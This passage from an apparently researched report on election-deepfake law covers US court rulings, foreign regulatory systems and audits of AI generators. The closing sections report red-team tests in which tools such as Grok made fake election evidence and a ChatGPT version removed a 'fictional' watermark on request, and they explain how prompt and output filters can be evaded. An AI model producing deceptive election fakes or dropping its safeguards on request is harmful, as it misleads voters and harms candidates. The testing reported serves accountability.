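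The order protects only the two plaintiffs. Watters relied on *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't block a policy on behalf of people who haven't sued. Montana can still enforce its law against everyone else, although another committee that sued would probably win as well. A committee with lawyers can get such an order in a few months, but a first-time candidate for the legislature may drop an advertisement rather than sue.

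Hawaii's 2024 law applied for much longer in each election cycle than the others. It restricted deceptive deepfakes of candidates from February of every election year until the general election, unless they carried a disclaimer. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website that was also a plaintiff in California, challenged the law together with a Hawaii resident. In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park held the law unconstitutional and barred the state from enforcing it.

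### Why strict scrutiny defeats the broad laws

An election deepfake law normally has to pass strict scrutiny. If it covers only deepfakes that hurt a candidate's chances, it discriminates by viewpoint as well as by content. For example, it would ban a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe but allow a fake video of her refusing one, even though both deceive voters.

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, and the plurality opinion rejected the idea that false statements lose First Amendment protection just because they are false. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit threw out Minnesota's ban on knowingly false claims about ballot questions, mainly because opponents can answer such claims.

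States usually lose on narrow tailoring. Judges ask whether the law covers harmless speech and whether a less restrictive measure would work about as well. AB 2839 failed both tests. It applied to clips that were only likely to cause harm, let uninjured people sue, and burdened satire that deceived no one.

The states have a serious defense. They argue that people trust what they see and hear more than what they read, and that a correction may come too late. New Hampshire voters received the Biden robocall two days before the primary, which left some time for a reply, but a fake released on election morning would leave almost none. They add that their laws cover only realistic fakes, and that speakers can still say anything if they label the fake. The Supreme Court has also upheld election laws under strict scrutiny, including a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place in *Burson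 v. Freeman* (1992).

But they need evidence that replies don't work. Minnesota offered declarations from two experts who said so. One of them, Professor Jeff Hancock, used ChatGPT to help draft his declaration, which cited a journal article that didn't exist. Provinzino refused to consider the declaration. The mistake doesn't show whether Hancock's conclusion was right, but it left Minnesota with only one expert.

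The argument that a fake released on election morning leaves too little time for a rebuttal supports restrictions over a much shorter period than the state laws cover. It is not a reason to require a warning on satire in July, let alone in February.

### Narrower laws that may survive

A law against election deception is safest in court when it targets lies about when, where or how to vote. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), a case about political clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may ban "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". A correction the next day can't help a voter who missed the election because of a false date. Such a law also applies regardless of which candidate the lie helps or whether AI produced it.

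Such laws can still cause disputes if they cover more than dates and places. Minnesota has a separate statute on false statements about voting, including statements about who is eligible to vote. In Minnesota Voters Alliance's *Plaintiff Appellants Principal Brief* (2024), the challengers argue that it threatens people who say the state constitution doesn't let felons vote until they have regained all their civil rights. This is a legal opinion, and a state shouldn't be able to punish it just because officials disagree. A trial judge was not persuaded by the challenge, and the challengers appealed to the Eighth Circuit. A law limited to dates, places and methods of voting would avoid most of this problem.

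Prosecutors can struggle to punish even the clearest lies. Before the 2016 election, Douglass Mackey posted images with the false claim that Hillary Clinton's supporters could vote by text message. A jury convicted him of conspiring against their right to vote, but the Second Circuit reversed the conviction in 2025 because there was too little evidence that he had agreed with anyone else to do it. A statute that made the lie itself a crime would not require proof of a conspiracy.

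A law based on defamation would also be safer. The fake bribery video makes a false factual claim that damages the candidate's reputation, and its creator knows it is false, which satisfies the actual malice rule in *Sullivan*. But the candidate usually has to sue, and she probably wouldn't get a judgment before the vote. California's law required knowledge or recklessness but not actual damage to reputation, so it covered more than defamation does.

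Sponsor disclosure rules have the best record in the Supreme Court. In *Citizens United* (2010), eight of the nine justices applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny and upheld federal rules requiring advertisers to disclose who paid for election advertisements. A state could probably require campaigns to disclose in paid advertisements that a realistic scene was made with AI, provided the notice was small. Public Citizen's model law requires the notice to be at least as large as any other text, which is legally riskier, though the model exempts satire.

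It also matters who has to make the disclosure. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit blocked a Maryland law from requiring newspapers' websites to publish details about the buyers of political advertisements they carried. A publisher that found this too much trouble could stop accepting such advertisements, whereas campaigns have a much stronger reason to keep advertising.

Each of the three kinds of law would have applied to some part of the New Hampshire case, but none would cover a fake rally crowd, a fabricated endorsement made with the celebrity's consent, or an anonymous clip that makes a candidate look kind.

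### Would a duty on generators do better?

A duty on AI companies should avoid the problem that defeated AB 2655, because Section 230 probably doesn't protect a company from liability for what its own generator makes. The First Amendment would still apply, and no court appears to have ruled on a law requiring generators to refuse election deepfakes. The closest test is xAI's challenge to Minnesota's law on "nudification" tools. That law covers any realistic image that exposes an identifiable person's intimate parts.

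xAI says that this law restricts protected expression and makes companies responsible for what users create even when they have safeguards, as Ticong reported. The courts haven't settled that question. Judge Donovan Frank declined to block the law because xAI had waited too long and hadn't shown irreparable harm, and the Eighth Circuit's later order only puts it on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

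Minnesota has a stronger case for its synthetic nudes law than a state would have for a law on election deepfakes. According to material given to legislators and cited by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, "nudify" apps had more than 24 million users in one month, and fewer than half of the apps in one study asked about consent. But the law's wording may be too broad. Indicator's *Musk sues Minnesota over synthetic nudes law* gives the example of an image of the politicians Chris Christie and JB Pritzker as sumo wrestlers. It also quotes a critic who thinks the law should have been limited to images made without consent, as Minnesota's revenge porn law is.

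Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, thinks the appeal may settle what a company must know before a state can punish it. Minnesota's law imposes strict liability, which the Supreme Court rejected for booksellers in *Smith v. California* (1959), because a seller who could be jailed for an obscene book he had never read would stock only the books he had inspected. The owner of an AI generator has the same reason to refuse any request it isn't sure about. A duty to take reasonable precautions, or to act on known misuse, would probably have a better chance of being upheld.

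#### Refusing requests

A law that requires an AI tool to refuse a request stops speech before anyone has made it and before a court has found anything unlawful. The state could reply that it is only regulating how a product works, and that the user can still hire an actor. But government can't freely burden the tools of speech. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used.

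A bigger problem is that a company running a generator would have to decide whether to refuse a request before it knew how the clip would be used. Laws on creators depend on facts such as whether the clip has a label, who receives it, and how close the election is. When Kohls asked for Harris's voice, no software could have predicted that he would label the video or that Musk would share it without saying it was a parody. A company that had to prevent the unlabeled version would have to refuse the labeled one as well. A duty to refuse would therefore usually restrict more speech than a law on creators aimed at the same harm, and courts are already ruling against the laws on creators because they restrict too much.

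False voting instructions are an exception, because the request itself gives the software most of the relevant information. Few people have an innocent reason, such as writing a film, to make the secretary of state's voice announce the wrong election date. A duty limited to these requests might survive a court challenge. A challenger could still point out that it wouldn't stop anyone with an open-weight model, and judges sometimes treat such a gap as a sign that a law is poorly tailored.

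#### Marking the output

Requiring a mark is compelled speech, because it makes a company, and perhaps its users, convey something they might not choose to. The First Amendment also restricts compelled speech. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, courts are more lenient when the government requires a business to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells.

A hidden mark recording that AI made a file has a good chance of passing that test, and unlike a large visible label, it doesn't spoil a parody. A mark that identified the user would be harder to defend. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out anonymous leaflets about a school tax. In a dispute over another AI disclosure rule, a trial judge refused to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data,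 and xAI's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

#### Whether the output is protected speech

Kohls had a message and used software to express it, so the video was his speech whether or not the software has any rights. His audience also has a right to receive it. A state might cite Judge Conway's early ruling in *Garcia* to argue that a machine has no free speech rights, so the First Amendment doesn't apply to what it produces. That argument would be stronger for text that a chatbot composed by itself, which no person had intended to say, than for an election deepfake.

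### Federal regulators and the effort to override state laws

Federal agencies have done little about election deepfakes outside the telephone rules. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, rejected Public Citizen's petition for a rule on AI advertisements. It said AI was already covered by a law that bars candidates, and people working for them, from fraudulently posing as another candidate's campaign in a damaging way. That law would not apply to a prankster with no connection to a candidate. In spring 2025 the FEC lost the quorum it needs to act. The FCC proposed in 2024 that radio and television stations announce when political advertisements use AI, but it never adopted the rule, which wouldn't have covered social media.

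President Donald Trump has tried to limit state regulation of AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the statute is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law. The Justice Department has already supported Musk's company against Minnesota's nudification law, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

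The order threatens duties on AI companies more than it threatens the typical election deepfake law. It tells officials to look for state laws that make AI companies alter truthful outputs or disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. The disclosure category could include a rule that developers must mark what their models produce. A law that punishes a campaign for spreading a deepfake doesn't regulate AI companies, though Congress could still override it.

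### Whom these laws deter

Laws that target creators work best against people who are easy to find. A campaign committee has a treasurer, an address and a bank account, and it has to identify itself on its flyers. A $1,000 fine would hardly trouble a well-funded committee, but Minnesota's threat to remove a winning candidate from office should worry any serious politician. For most campaigns, the easiest response is to add a label or choose a less realistic picture.

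An anonymous account or a foreign government has no reason to do either, so a state that wants to stop them has to rely on the platform, the generator, or investigators who can trace the file.

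## How other countries divide the duties

The European Union, Brazil, India and South Korea all rely on platforms to deal with deepfakes whose creators nobody can find. None gives platforms protection as broad as Section 230's, and all allow restrictions on political speech that would probably fail in an American court. They differ considerably in what they expect of platforms and in whether they also punish the people who make and share deepfakes.

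### The European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, covers deepfakes in two ways. The first is a notice-and-action rule for every service that hosts users' content. Anyone can report a post as illegal. A service that knows about illegal content keeps its immunity only if it acts "expeditiously". A notice counts as knowledge if a diligent company could tell from it, without a detailed legal examination, that the post is illegal. The DSA sets no deadline in hours, and it bars governments from making platforms monitor everything users post.

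Unlike an American platform under *Zeran*, a European platform could be liable for ignoring a candidate who proves that a clip is fake. This applies only if the clip is also illegal, which depends mostly on national law. For example, a fabricated confession is probably defamatory in most member states, but a fabricated rally crowd may not break any law.

The second way applies even to legal content. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess at least once a year the risks their services create for "civic discourse and electoral processes", and take reasonable measures to reduce them. The DSA's examples of such measures include prominently marking realistic fakes of people and events. The separate duty to mark AI output under Article 50 of the AI Act falls on other companies too. A platform can meet the risk duty by labeling a misleading clip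 or recommending it to fewer people, without deleting it. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission doesn't appear to have fined anyone over an election deepfake. It came closest in May 2024, shortly before the European Parliament elections, when it ordered Microsoft to hand over information about the risks of Bing's generative AI tools, including deepfakes that could mislead voters. That December it opened a case against TikTok over Romania's annulled presidential election, but this mainly concerned TikTok's recommendations and paid political content. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges and poor access to data.

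A risk duty is hard to enforce against election deepfakes because one deepfake doesn't prove that a platform's precautions were unreasonable. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin on Facebook showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing that she had withdrawn. Meta took it down after people had already seen it, and Connolly won. To justify fining Meta, the Commission would have had to show a wider failure.

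The DSA also does more than the other systems to discourage over-blocking. A platform that removes a post must give the user reasons and consider a complaint free of charge, and it must suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices. These rules mean that careless removals create more work for the platform, although an appeal may still not be resolved before the campaign ends.

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 10, 2025. It binds sponsors, the agencies they hire, and the publishers that carry their advertisements. Each advertisement must state that it is political, who paid for it and which election it concerns. The regulation also restricts the use of personal data to target advertisements. In the last month before an election, publishers must deal with complaints within 48 hours. The maximum fine is 6% of annual income or turnover.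 A deepfake with an accurate label could comply with these rules, but the label would identify the sponsor for a candidate who wanted to sue.

In response, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU. Google had done the same in Brazil in 2024, after the country's electoral court required a public archive of such advertisements. Withdrawing prevents paid deepfakes on those services, but it also removes every honest political advertisement. Creators can still post deepfakes there for free.

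### Brazil

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court writes the campaign rules and decides cases under them. In February 2024 it banned campaigns from using synthetic audio or video of a person to help or harm a candidate, even if that person consents. A candidate who breaks the ban can lose the nomination or the office. Other AI-made campaign material needs a label. During the election period, platforms share liability if they don't immediately remove AI-made material that breaks the labeling rules, even if no court has ordered them to.

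The court tightened these rules for the general election of October 4, 2026. Mann (2026), in *Brazil's Electoral Court Tightens Internet and AI Rules for 2026 Vote*, lists new platform duties and a 72-hour blackout before the vote, during which campaigns may not release new AI-made material about candidates. A blackout that short is easier to justify than the months-long American restrictions. The 2026 rules also require AI companies to keep their chatbots from recommending candidates, even if a voter asks, though this duty has little to do with deepfakes.

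Platforms also face more liability under Brazil's general law. Until 2025, a platform was usually liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove the post. In June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled, 8–3, that this standard protected victims too little. A platform can now be liable for ignoring a private complaint about most kinds of illegal content, although defamation claims still generally need a court order. For paid advertisements and posts spread by bots, the court presumes the platform is liable unless it shows it acted diligently and promptly. The ruling left the electoral court's rules in place. Two of the three dissenters, Kassio Nunes Marques and André Mendonça, were leading the electoral court by the 2026 campaign.

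In the hardest case of that campaign, the source of the AI video was known. On July 25 former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, addressed his party's convention as an AI avatar with a synthetic voice and endorsed his son Flávio for president. *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the avatar as letting him campaign despite a ban on his communications. According to *Brazil's Top Electoral Court Weighs a Bolsonaro Deepfake* (Silva Santos, 2026), the electoral court had to decide whether an AI video is unlawful even if it deceives nobody.

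Mendonça proposed a legal test on August 25, and the next week the court agreed on a definition of a deepfake. It concluded that the avatar wasn't one and punished nobody (Ribeiro, 2026, *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*). That seems sensible, because nobody at the convention could have thought Bolsonaro was in the room. But it is hard to reconcile with a rule that bans synthetic video "even with authorization". A cautious campaign would have avoided such avatars for two and a half years, including a round of municipal elections, and learned only a month before the vote that at least some were lawful.

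Less information is available about removals. By mid-September the court had taken down more than 40 items in disputes between the campaigns of Flávio Bolsonaro and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Mídia* (2026), a Russian state-owned service's summary of other outlets' reporting. The total includes unproved accusations of crimes and advertisements that broke other rules, so the number of deepfakes is unknown. It also excludes items that platforms removed without an order.

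The court has also tried to help candidates find fakes. On August 26, it and Google began inviting candidates to register with YouTube's Likeness ID, a tool for detecting deepfakes of them (Diarra, 2026, *Brazil*). YouTube pays for the search, and the candidate, who knows best what she said, can decide whether to complain.

### India

On May 6, 2024, more than two weeks after voting began in that year's general election, the Election Commission of India told political parties to remove any deepfake from their accounts within three hours of being notified of it. The instruction applied to parties rather than platforms and created no new penalty, though the commission reminded parties of existing criminal laws. In 2025 the commission added that campaigns must not use AI to misrepresent a person without consent and must keep records of the AI material they produce.

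In February 2026, the government amended its rules for online intermediaries, cutting the time platforms have to remove unlawful material after a court order or official notice from 36 hours to three. A platform that misses the deadline can lose its immunity for what users post. Alongside labeling duties, the amendment requires services that let users create synthetic media to take reasonable technical measures against certain outputs, including clips that falsely depict what a real person said or did in a way likely to deceive.

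This rule is the closest of any in the four systems to a duty to refuse. An American version would have the same weaknesses: the service has to judge a clip before anybody posts it, and open-weight models are largely out of reach.

A platform can delete a post within three hours but can rarely find out in that time whether it is fake, so it will probably obey nearly every order. This gives the officials who send the orders a lot of power. In April 2024, for example, X withheld four posts by Indian parties and politicians on the commission's orders, though it publicly disagreed with them. The posts were ordinary campaign attacks, not deepfakes.

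India has published no count of election deepfakes comparable to South Korea's, but interviews provide some evidence of creators' motives. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 37 people in India just after the 2024 vote, including political consultants, influencers and fact-checkers. The researchers heard of few deceptive deepfakes. Creators often made their use of AI obvious, with a label or a cartoonish style, partly to reduce legal risk and partly to protect their reputations.

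This suggests that ordinary legal risk can influence professionals who have clients and reputations to protect. It is weak evidence about the three-hour rules, since one came in the middle of the election and the other almost two years later. People secretly making illegal fakes were also unlikely to volunteer for interviews with researchers.

### South Korea

South Korea has the strictest ban and by far the best data. Since January 2024, Article 82-8 of its election law has forbidden anyone to make, edit, share or post AI-made sound, images or video that are "difficult to distinguish from reality" for campaigning in the 90 days before an election. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (roughly $7,000 to $34,000). Before the 90-day period, such material is legal if it is labeled.

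South Korea's ban grew out of experience with an avatar of Yoon Suk Yeol, which his campaign used in the 2022 presidential race to give cheeky answers to voters' questions. A few months later, candidates in local elections used the avatar to make it look as if Yoon, by then president, had endorsed them. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), legislators first leaned toward allowing labeled AI material, then chose a blanket ban after one of them argued that fake videos were too hard to define. Brazil's electoral court faced the same problem of defining deepfakes and resolved it by exempting Bolsonaro's avatar. Using that avatar would have been a crime in South Korea if it had been realistic enough, because the convention was 71 days before the vote.

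South Korea's National Election Commission looks for violations and asks websites to delete them, which they must do without delay. The commission detected 387 deepfake posts before the April 2024 legislative election, according to Asia Business Daily's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel*. In the 2025 presidential election it recorded 10,510. By May 20, 2026, two weeks before that year's local elections, it had requested 8,832 deletions, and Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the number was rising by hundreds a day.

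Punishment is much rarer. The same 8,832 deletion requests came with two criminal complaints, one request for an investigation and 32 warnings, or about one formal step for every 250 requests. The police eventually investigated 87 people over deepfakes in the 2026 elections and referred 26 to prosecutors, up from 26 investigated and 3 referred the year before, according to 최 (2026), *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*. Deepfakes accounted for only about 1% of the 8,192 people investigated for election offenses. The Korea Daily's *Election Law Violations* (2026) reports that prosecutors indicted 1,947 people, including 138 winning candidates, but doesn't give a separate figure for deepfakes.

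Journalists have reported at least three "firsts" in South Korea's enforcement. Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* described a complaint in May 2025. In December 2025 the commission announced fines of 5 million won each for two people, which MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) called the first enforcement of the law. Korea JoongAng Daily described a February 2026 complaint against Park Seong-jin, who was running for mayor of a district in Ulsan, as the first to the police. Park had posted a fake news report with an AI-generated anchor, in which *Time* magazine named him the person to lead the district. He withdrew two weeks after the complaint.

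Platforms delete illegal posts more slowly than "without delay" implies. Asia Business Daily's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports the commission's figures for four elections between 2022 and 2025, which a member of the National Assembly obtained. Korean platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete an illegal post, and foreign ones took 13.6 days, about as long as the official campaign for a local election. Of 251,379 posts, 11,105 were still online. Platforms may handle deepfakes faster or slower than this, because most of the posts broke the rules on publishing opinion polls and less than 5% were deepfakes. The commission also can't see what people share in private group chats.

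The ban clearly covers speech that harms nobody. In May 2026 an AI image circulated of a man who looked like the candidate Cho Kuk, seen from behind as he carried his shopping through a market. Cho's campaign said it hadn't made the image. Korea JoongAng Daily mentions it as an example of the problem, though it is hard to see how believing the image was real would harm a voter. The commission says people often ask it why it is interfering with posts by fans.

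Officials read the law broadly as well. In 2025 the commission told web portals that "any possibility" of misleading a voter was a violation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. A year later the interior minister said that campaigning with AI was illegal with or without a label, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the Election, Fake News Using AI Will Be Severely Punished* (2026). These statements give portals a strong reason to delete whatever the commission flags, and probably some content it hasn't flagged.

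Open Net Korea, a digital rights group, challenged the ban in the Constitutional Court on October 1, 2025. *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) argues that the law punishes satire, true statements and labeled material, and that an older offense of publishing false facts already covers the harmful cases. The second point is strong, and Park's case supports it, because the commission accused him of spreading false information almost a month before the 90-day ban began. Open Net Korea goes too far in calling the law unprecedented worldwide, since Brazil's 2024 wording was almost as broad.

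Website operators can contest a deletion request in court, but doing so can take years. Two days before the legislative election of April 2020, a regional election commission told the operator of a women's online forum to delete several posts, none of which was a deepfake. She sued and lost on appeal. In *2023두39601 정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025), the Supreme Court overturned that decision and sent the case back, more than five and a half years after the election.

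### Judging whether these systems work

South Korea has shown that a government can run a system like this on a large scale and that foreign platforms will mostly comply. This required a large staff, including a 440-member team at the election commission. American platforms obey these deletion requests abroad even though Section 230 would protect them at home, so the obstacle in the United States is legal rather than technical.

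It is much harder to tell whether the rules reduced the number of deepfakes in any of these countries. South Korea's count rose from 387 to 10,510 in 14 months under the same law, but the tools improved in that time and the commission may have searched harder. Without the ban, the number might have been higher still. Comparing countries doesn't help much because they count differently. Brazil's 40 removals are court decisions in a dispute between two campaigns, while South Korea's count includes deepfakes of shopping trips. The countries also have different parties, media and courts, any of which could matter more than the deepfake rules.

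All four systems put more pressure on platforms to remove material than to leave it up, though the EU partly offsets this with appeals and penalties for abusive notices. A ban that applies regardless of truth or consent, like South Korea's, restricts lawful speech, but it is easier for platforms to enforce because they have to judge only whether a clip is realistic, AI-made and meant for campaigning. Japan's milder rule starts on March 1, 2027. According to the Japanese government's outline, *公職選挙法及び特定電気通信による情報の流通によって発生する権利侵害等への対処に関する法律の一部を改正する法律 概要*, people who distribute realistic AI-made election images or video online will have to label them, and large platforms will have to reduce the risks to fair elections. Cartoons and trivial edits are exempt.

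These systems would have divided responsibility for the New Hampshire robocall differently. South Korea's ban would probably have covered both Kramer and the magician, since it applies to making a deepfake as well as spreading it. India's 2026 rules would have required ElevenLabs to take measures against such a recording. The DSA would have done little, because a carrier that only transmits a call has no duty to act on notices about its content.

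| Rules | Who is bound | Trigger | Deadline | Main penalty | Known results and signs of over-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Digital Services Act | Hosting services; the largest platforms also have risk duties | Notice of illegal content; yearly risk assessment | "Expeditiously" | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | No known fine over an election deepfake; users can appeal removals |
| EU: political advertising regulation | Sponsors, agencies and publishers | Any political advertisement | 48 hours for complaints in the last month | Up to 6% of annual income or turnover | Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements |
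| Brazil | Campaigns, platforms and chatbot providers | Deepfake or unlabeled AI material in a campaign | Immediate removal | Loss of nomination or office; platforms share liability | More than 40 court removals by mid-September 2026, not all deepfakes; consensual avatars in doubt until September |
| India | Parties, platforms and services that generate media | Notice to a party; court order or official notice to a platform | Three hours | Loss of immunity for platforms; existing criminal law for users | No official count; X withheld ordinary political posts on official orders |
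| South Korea | Everyone; websites must delete on request | Realistic AI material used for campaigning within 90 days of a vote | Without delay | Seven years in prison or 50 million won | 10,510 posts in 2025; 26 people referred to prosecutors in 2026; covers satire, true statements and labeled material |

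## Tests of whether image, video and voice generators refuse

India's rule that services must block deceptive fakes of real people depends on software being able to tell a deceptive request from a lawful one. An American court would be relying on the same ability if it found a developer negligent for lacking a filter. Since early 2024, researchers and journalists have tested how often generators refuse deceptive requests. The results vary greatly between companies, and sometimes between two versions of one product. Hardly anyone has tested how often generators refuse requests they should grant.

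### How a generator refuses

A developer can build refusal into the model by leaving politicians' pictures out of the training data, so that the model never learns their faces. If the image tool is part of a chatbot, the developer can also train the chatbot to decline certain requests. This training handles wording that no programmer anticipated, but it is inconsistent, so the model may grant a request that it declined the day before.

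A prompt filter is a separate program that checks the request before the model runs. It is cheap and can catch a candidate's name or a stated purpose, but it runs before the picture exists, so it can't catch details that the generator adds and nobody requested. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, said that some tools in the center's tests had added unrequested government seals and real officials to fake images. An output filter, which checks the finished picture, could catch the seal, but it costs more because the company also has to pay to generate the pictures it rejects.

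Companies can also block the names of particular people. In 2024 OpenAI's software sometimes removed a politician's name from a request before passing it to the image model. A list of names is workable for presidents and senators, but much harder to keep for the hundreds of candidates who run in a single state, some of whom share a name with thousands of other people.

A voice-cloning company can verify consent by having the customer read a sentence aloud and using software to compare the recording with the voice to be copied. A campaign can easily pass by having its own candidate read the sentence, but the check always blocks a comedian who wants to clone the governor's voice, even for an obvious joke. Consumer Reports found in March 2025 that four of six voice-cloning companies had no technical safeguard to confirm that the speaker had consented.

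As with the Harris video, the company can't use any of these methods to learn what the user will do with the result. A realistic photo of mail ballots in a dumpster could illustrate an article about election rumors or be used as fake evidence of fraud.

A company that hosts its generator can partly make up for this by monitoring account activity over time. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated news stories under the names of seven imaginary reporters. A filter that judged each request separately would probably have passed most of that work, since drafting a news story is an ordinary request. But some of the stories had appeared in legitimate outlets before OpenAI intervened.

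### What the companies promised

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies signed a voluntary accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections. The signers included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Stability AI, ElevenLabs and X, but not the image company Midjourney. The accord covered realistic fakes of candidates and election officials, and false information about when, where and how to vote. The signers agreed to develop technology to reduce the risks, look for such material on their services and be open about their policies. The accord did not require their generators to refuse any particular request, and it had no penalties.

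Some companies had made more specific promises of their own. In January 2024 OpenAI said that its image generator, DALL·E, would decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. Before the European elections that June, Kayser-Bril found in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* that two of the largest providers weren't following safety measures they had recently announced.

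By August 2026, Norden could no longer find the accord's website or any recent reporting on the signers' progress. He thought the political climate had let companies "off the hook".

The companies' current rules differ a good deal. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compared them in June. Google described its rules for search, advertising and YouTube, but not what would stop its image and video tools from making deceptive material. Meta's election statement similarly left out the Meta AI generator, although the terms for its Llama models forbid the "creation or promotion of disinformation". Microsoft had published nothing new since 2024. ElevenLabs, Snap and the French company Mistral had election rules and some safeguards. xAI had no clear election policy.

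In 2025, OpenAI dropped its general refusal to depict real people and began allowing many images of public figures. According to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company later announced, in an October 20 update, that requests for images of election interference, or images that might discourage voting, would produce a cartoon instead of a realistic picture. OpenAI also bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, including images and video, though campaigns may use its products for planning, translation and everyday writing.

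### The tests of 2024

The best-known early test came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation. Its researchers wrote 40 prompts about the US presidential election and tried each on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio, for a total of 160 tests. They counted a failure when a tool produced an image that could support a false claim about a candidate or about election fraud. The tools failed in 41% of tests. Midjourney failed most often, in 65% of its tests, while the other three combined failed in about a third of theirs.

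ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator refused every request for a picture of a candidate, but refused much less often when asked for scenes of election fraud. This makes sense because a list of banned words can block "Biden" but has nothing to match in a request for ballots in a dumpster.

Midjourney then promised to block images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump before the election. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI election misinformation* reports that Midjourney still produced misleading images of the two men half the time in a second test. That test also covered three European leaders. Overall, Midjourney failed 40% of the tests and ChatGPT failed about 3%, according to Dawn. ChatGPT's low failure rate shows that blocking a few very famous people was technically possible in 2024, so Midjourney's high rate reflected its own poor safeguards.

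Voice tools did worse. That May, the same group tested six voice-cloning services and got a convincing fake of a politician in 193 of 240 attempts.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gave three image generators 20 prompts based on false news stories. xAI's Grok produced images for 16 of them, Midjourney for nine and DALL·E for two. With only 20 prompts, Grok's true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, even if the prompts were a random selection of such requests, which they weren't. The gap between Grok and DALL·E is still far too large to be luck.

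### The tests of 2025 and 2026

After OpenAI relaxed its rules, Columbia University's Tow Center asked six image and video generators to show 15 politicians, technology executives and other public figures at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Grok made anything the testers wanted, ChatGPT allowed images of about half of the people, and the video generator Sora was highly restricted. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and Sora, so the difference between them must have come from its product decisions rather than from what it was able to block.

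The Brennan Center ran the broadest test for the 2026 midterms, from February to August. Its researchers first asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence supporting familiar election conspiracy theories. Most chatbots declined, but Grok wrote the prompts, at one point responding that election disinformation wasn't on its list of disallowed activities. The researchers then gave the prompts to image, video and audio tools, and every tool made convincing fakes. These included a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters.

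The center didn't give a failure rate for each tool. Norden said only that each had produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. This shows that no company blocked all deceptive items, but the results can't be compared between companies or with the 2024 tests.

Ahmed, who worked on the study, describes two problems that a simple count of refusals would miss. The slower version of ChatGPT offered to make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a "fictional" watermark, which it wouldn't remove, but the faster version removed it on request. OpenAI has since fixed this. Some tools also refused only in part, producing most of what the user wanted but leaving out the incriminating detail. Runway, for example, drew the requested scene of someone tampering with ballots but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, a change Ahmed found easy to undo. An auditor could reasonably score that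 picture as either a refusal or a failure.

In October the center repeated its image tests. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election*, concluded that only one of the six companies had really improved: OpenAI, whose generator now answered the fraud prompts with cartoons. Meta AI and Google's Gemini got worse. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, and Gemini's images were more realistic and no longer had a visible watermark. The other three changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), so the results were more mixed than Ahmed and Doyle's title suggests.

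Within days, NewsGuard published a much worse result for OpenAI. In *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), OpenAI's new image generator produced false images about midterm candidates 80% of the time. This is consistent with the Brennan Center's finding, because the cartoon rule covers pictures of election interference, such as fraud at a polling place, which most false pictures of a candidate don't show. A fake photo of a candidate in an embarrassing situation may therefore still look real.

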